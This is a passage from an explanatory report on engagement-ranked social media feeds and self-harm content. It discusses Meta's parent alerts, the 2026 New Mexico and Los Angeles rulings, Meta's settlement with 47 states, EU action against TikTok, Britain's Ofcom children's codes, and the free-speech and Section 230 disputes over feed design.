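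A narrower rule could keep more of this support. A platform could stop recommending posts about self-harm to anyone but still show people such posts from accounts they follow, provided the posts don't encourage self-harm. The audits found that recommended feeds can fill with this material after a user lingers on it, and the rule would prevent that without estimating anyone's state of mind. Most people see few of these posts, so their feeds would barely change. But the rule would make supportive strangers harder to find, and none of the studies above tested whether the benefit outweighs that loss.

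People who want stronger protection could turn on a setting that reduces sad or distressing posts for a month. This would work much like RankAid, except that the user would supply the vulnerability score. Few people change their settings, so this option could supplement a default that protects everyone but not replace it.

Detection is still useful when a mistake does little harm. In the example above, each correct flag comes with about three wrong ones, so a response is worthwhile only if it helps a person in crisis more than three times as much as it harms someone who isn't. Showing a helpline panel easily meets this condition, and re-ranking the feed for an evening probably does too. Telling someone else about the person's apparent distress is much harder to justify.

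### Alerting parents

In 2026, Meta began notifying parents if their teenager attempts several Instagram searches about suicide or self-harm in quick succession. The alerts cover phrases that promote suicide or self-harm or suggest that the teenager wants to hurt themselves, as well as plain terms such as "suicide". They go only to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, and they include advice on how to raise the subject. Meta launched the alerts in four English-speaking countries and extended them worldwide in August.

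In July the company extended the alerts to teenagers' conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, according to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). It is also building a way to contact emergency services if anyone's conversation with the chatbot suggests an imminent risk of suicide. It already contacts them about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals the year before. In October it extended the alerts to searches on Facebook, according to Bell's *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (2026).

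The case for the alerts is strong when a parent is supportive and doesn't know that anything is wrong. A parent can stay with a child, remove medicines from the house and call a doctor, none of which a feed can do. Repeated searches are also better evidence than a pause on a sad video, because the teenager has typed the words. But a teenager may search several times for a school essay or because a friend is in trouble. Meta accepts that it will sometimes alert parents without real cause for concern, but it did not publish an estimate of how often. It says it chose a threshold of a few searches to err on the side of caution.

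The Molly Rose Foundation objected as soon as Meta announced the alerts. Its chief executive, Andy Burrows, said "forced disclosures could do more harm than good" and that the notifications would leave parents "panicked and ill-prepared" for the conversations that followed (Moore, *Instagram to alert parents if teens search for self-harm and suicide content*). He accused Meta of passing responsibility to parents while Instagram's algorithm still recommended harmful material. Papyrus, another suicide-prevention charity, welcomed the effort to involve parents but said the underlying problem remained, according to DESIblitz.

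Alerting parents is most dangerous for a teenager whose parent is part of the problem, such as a boy whose father beats him. Meta tells parents and teenagers about the alerts in advance, which is fairer than monitoring teenagers secretly but gives frightened teenagers a reason to search elsewhere. Those who do will miss the sources of help that Instagram shows when it blocks searches clearly associated with suicide and self-harm. In the first Koko trial, fear that a helpline would send the police was one of the most common reasons people gave for not seeking help. Fear of a parent finding out could deter teenagers in the same way.

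The alerts also don't help teenagers whose parents don't use the supervision tools, or those who never search because the feed already shows them the posts. Burrows is right that Meta should fix its recommendations first, since that would protect these teenagers too and wouldn't expose anyone's distress. If Meta keeps the alerts, it could reduce the danger by letting teenagers choose in advance which trusted adult would receive them, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. It should also ask families afterwards whether an alert led to help or made things worse at home, because the number of alerts sent doesn't measure either outcome.

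## What have courts and regulators required of engagement-driven design?

In 2026, American courts made Meta pay for harm to teenagers and limit when and how long teenagers use its apps, but did not make it stop ranking posts by predicted engagement. British rules go further and require platforms to keep some harmful posts out of children's recommendations. The European Union can demand changes to the ranking itself, and in February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding against TikTok.

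### The verdicts of March 2026

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 on two legal theories, which the court tried separately. In the first phase, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer-protection law 75,000 times by misleading people about the risks of its platforms. The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total.

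In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Judge Bryan Biedscheid explains how the jurors reached the figure of 75,000. They had to count the people under 18 who used a platform because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The verdict is therefore a finding about deception, and the 75,000 is not a count of people who became ill. It would include a teenager who joined without knowing the alleged risks and came to no harm, but not one whom Instagram made miserable and who would have joined anyway.

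The Los Angeles jury did have to consider injury, because negligence under California law requires a failure to take reasonable care that was a substantial factor in the person's harm. It found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million in damages, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The jury did not order any change to the feed. Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)).

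Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and the courts have chosen a few as test cases. The next two teenagers selected for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with every company. When a second Los Angeles trial began in late October, Meta settled with both plaintiffs, which left Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant. By settling, companies avoid a verdict on whether their platforms harmed the plaintiffs.

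### New Mexico's order on remedies

The second phase concerned public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as clean air. The state wanted fundamental changes to Meta's apps and algorithms, and Meta warned that it might withdraw from New Mexico if the demands were impractical (DRG News, 2026). The state's proposals included a ban on autoplay (KVIA, *$375 Million landmark verdict against Meta; judge rejects request to postpone trial*, 2026).

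On 6 August, Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance. He adopted an analogy from Meta's lawyers that compared the platforms to a factory, the posts and advertisements to its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children to its pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment.

Biedscheid accepted much of the case against engagement ranking. He cited a 2023 internal Meta presentation that described the ranking for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms". He also found that recommendations can create harmful feedback loops. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could build safety more closely into its ranking, ask users more often what they value, and measure that value over longer periods.

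Even so, the judge ordered no change to how Meta ranks posts. He called the state's proposals "vague and aspirational" and thought they would probably violate the constitutional protection of free speech and Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He also refused to restrict autoplay and infinite scroll, partly because the whole industry uses them and only Meta was in court.

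Meta is no longer allowed to recommend an under-18's account to an adult who isn't already connected to them. A 2019 internal review found that 26 per cent of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers.

For posts, Biedscheid relied on education. For their first 30 days, new teenage users must see a daily information screen on subjects that include "rabbit holes" and how to reset the algorithm. This leaves users to act on the information themselves, which someone in a crisis may be unable to do.

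The order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new features, and Meta has said it will appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Torrez called the judgment "historic" but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do to protect children online (KANW, 2026).

### The settlement with 47 states

On 26 August, Meta settled with 47 states, ending a federal trial in its second week. The states had accused Meta of designing features to addict children and hiding this from the public (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The court entered the agreement as a judgment the same day, so its deadlines are already running (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026).

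The table compares its terms for under-18s, as EPIC, an American privacy group, and Meta describe them, with those of the New Mexico order.

| | New Mexico order | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook and Instagram combined | At most 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent allows more |
| Night | No notifications from 10 pm to 7 am | No access from midnight to 6 am, by default |
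| School hours | No notifications | Notifications muted by default |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Hidden by default |
| Autoplay | No change | Teenagers can turn it off |
| Ranking of posts | No change | Teenagers can choose a chronological feed |
| Duration | Five years | Ten years for most terms |

(New Mexico's ban on notifications has exceptions, including messages from people the teenager is connected to.)

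New Mexico's limit averages three hours a day, but a teenager could spend ten hours a day on Instagram for nine days before reaching it. A daily limit is better at preventing such binges, and should also greatly reduce use by the heaviest users. In New Mexico, the top 1 per cent of teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day on it, so a two-hour daily limit would cut their use by at least 170 minutes.

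Neither limit affects what the feed shows in the time that remains, and Amnesty International's tests of TikTok showed that a feed can fill with mental-health videos in far less than two hours. The settlement also requires "age-appropriate" controls on harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm, which could keep some posts out of the feed, but personalised ranking remains the default. Few people change a default, so the chronological feed will probably matter most where parents use their power to require it. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement* (2026) says the deal forces Meta to "rebuild core parts" of its apps, which is a fair description of the limits on access but exaggerates the changes to ranking.

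The headline figure of $17 billion is partly conditional. According to Scientific American, Meta will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years, and a further $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube accept similar restrictions and match that payment. The guaranteed part averages $1.27 billion a year, or about 0.6 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue. The condition addresses a weakness in suing one company at a time, which is that teenagers who reach a two-hour limit may switch to other apps, as adults who quit Instagram did.

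Calvert (2026) points out in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that no party to a settlement gets everything it wanted. The states gained restrictions that a judge might have refused to impose, and Meta avoided a jury's decision on whether it had harmed children.

### Does a finding of liability prove that the feed caused harm?

Scientists can leave a question open until better evidence arrives, but a civil court has to decide the case, and needs only to find that a claim is more likely true than not. The legal test of cause is also broad. Under the New Mexico jury instruction that guided Biedscheid, a cause need not be the only explanation for a harm, as long as it is "reasonably connected as a significant link". The coroner at the Molly Russell inquest used a similar threshold.

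The law also holds defendants responsible for harm to people who were already vulnerable. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital Superfund site* compares this part of the ruling to the rule about a plaintiff with an "eggshell skull", whose injury counts in full even though a healthier person would have escaped it. Biedscheid agreed that poverty, abuse and a shortage of care damage young people's mental health in New Mexico, but ruled that they didn't excuse Meta from responsibility for making matters worse.

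Biedscheid went beyond this threshold and accepted estimates for the whole state. Zachary Ward, an expert witness for New Mexico, used a 2023 school survey and earlier research to estimate that one in ten people aged 11 to 17 had a mental-health problem they would not have had without social media. He adjusted for other influences that the survey recorded. Estimates like this rest on the assumption that social media use causes any difference in mental health that remains between heavier and lighter users after these adjustments.

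In the survey, for example, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36 per cent more likely than others to have symptoms of depression. Suppose a school has 500 students in each group, and 100 of the lighter users and 136 of the heavier users have symptoms. If heavy use explains the whole gap, then 36 of the 236 students with symptoms, or 15 per cent, would not have them without it. If students go online more because they are depressed, the number could be zero, and the survey answers would be the same.

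Meta's experts argued that scientific studies don't definitively establish that social media causes mental-health problems. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including the testimony of doctors and teachers. He wrote that harm was a "highly probable result" of Meta's practices even without the percentages. His approach is reasonable for deciding whether a company should take precautions, but it is a poor way to measure the size of the effect, because doctors see the young people who are ill and can't observe how the same patients would have fared without Instagram.

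The estimates also concern social media as a whole, and none of the decisions isolates the effect of ranking by engagement. Biedscheid found Meta responsible for a combination of notifications, like counts, recommendations and contact with predators, and the Los Angeles verdict is about one woman.

### Europe's duty to reduce risks

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include harm to minors and serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. The assessment must cover the recommender system, and the steps can include changing it. These platforms must also offer at least one version of each feed that isn't based on profiling the user. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company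 up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, without having to prove that the company injured anyone in particular.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors directly address engagement ranking. They advise platforms to prioritise what children explicitly say they want over signals from their behaviour, and to turn off autoplay and push notifications by default. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies with the Digital Services Act.

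The Commission first succeeded against TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching and liking videos. TikTok withdrew the rewards scheme from the EU, and the Commission made the withdrawal binding in August 2024. Enforcement under the Act can therefore lead a company to remove an engagement feature entirely, although this one was new and easy to remove.

In its main case against TikTok, the Commission reached the preliminary view in February 2026 that the app's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations break the Act. It considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, which fits the small effect TikTok reportedly found in its own test. The Commission suggested that TikTok would need to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok disputed the findings and does not have to change anything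 until the Commission adopts a final decision or accepts binding commitments. The Commission opened a similar case against Meta in May 2024 over addictive design and "rabbit holes" on Facebook and Instagram.

### Britain's rules for children's feeds

Ofcom's children's codes, in force since July 2025, set out how platforms can meet their duties under the Online Safety Act. If a recommender poses a medium or high risk of showing children the most harmful kinds of content, the platform should keep that content out of children's feeds. This includes pornography and posts that encourage, promote or give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Platforms should also keep out posts that are likely to fall into these categories but haven't yet been reviewed. They should make other harmful material, such as violent or bullying posts, much less prominent.

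A platform may use different methods if it can show they meet the same duties. Ofcom can fine companies up to £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The codes change what can appear in a child's feed, but a platform can still rank the remaining content by predicted engagement. The Molly Rose Foundation's surveys have so far found only a small, uncertain fall in teenagers' exposure to high-risk content since the codes took effect.

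### The dispute over design and speech

Platforms argue that deciding which posts to show is a form of speech, as it is for a newspaper editor. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court largely agreed where a platform arranges posts according to its own standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to how users behave. A platform that promotes whatever people will probably click is not expressing an opinion about the posts, so there is a good argument for giving such a feed less First Amendment protection. Real feeds are harder to classify because they combine predicted clicks with judgements about quality and decency, and a court would have to separate the two.

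Judges already disagree about which design rules restrict speech. Judge Biedscheid thought he could safely order like counts hidden because they have little to do with content, but thought it legally dangerous to order changes to the feed. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let stand most of a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors, partly because the companies' trade group had not shown that such feeds are generally expressive. But it blocked the law's rule on like counts as a restriction on speech.

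A related problem is Section 230, which prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. Platforms argue that selecting and ordering posts is what a publisher does, and a federal appeals court accepted this argument in *Force v. Facebook* (2019). The New Mexico Department of Justice explains that the state sued Meta over the design of its products to avoid this argument. Judge Biedscheid allowed the claim, citing a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast users were travelling. The filter could encourage dangerous driving regardless of what anyone posted.

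He also cited *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which another appeals court ruled that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were its own expression. If a platform's ranking is its own speech, the Constitution may protect it, but Section 230 should not, because that law covers other people's speech.

One way to separate design from content is to ask whether the harm would remain if every post were harmless. With infinite scroll and late notifications it clearly would, because a child who scrolls through cat videos until 3 am still loses sleep. With a feed full of self-harm posts, most of the danger lies in what the posts contain. The American design theory is therefore weakest for people in crisis. Legislators could partly avoid this problem with a rule that names no topic, such as a limit on how much of a feed any one subject may fill. That limit would interrupt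 a run of posts about despair, but it would also restrict harmless interests such as football.

British and European law can address harmful content more directly, but a company that faces a large fine for recommending a dangerous post, and none for hiding a helpful one, has a reason to hide both. Models like the one Jamie and colleagues used make this risk worse because they often mislabel such posts. A teenager's account of how she stopped harming herself could easily disappear from other teenagers' feeds.

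Defenders of these laws can reply that recovery stories fall outside Ofcom's definition of the most harmful content, and that the Digital Services Act lists damage to free expression among the risks platforms must assess. These safeguards will have little effect unless someone checks that platforms follow them. Regulators could require platforms to have independent reviewers examine a random sample of the posts they hide from children, and to publish how many were supportive. Companies would then also be accountable for hiding too many supportive posts.
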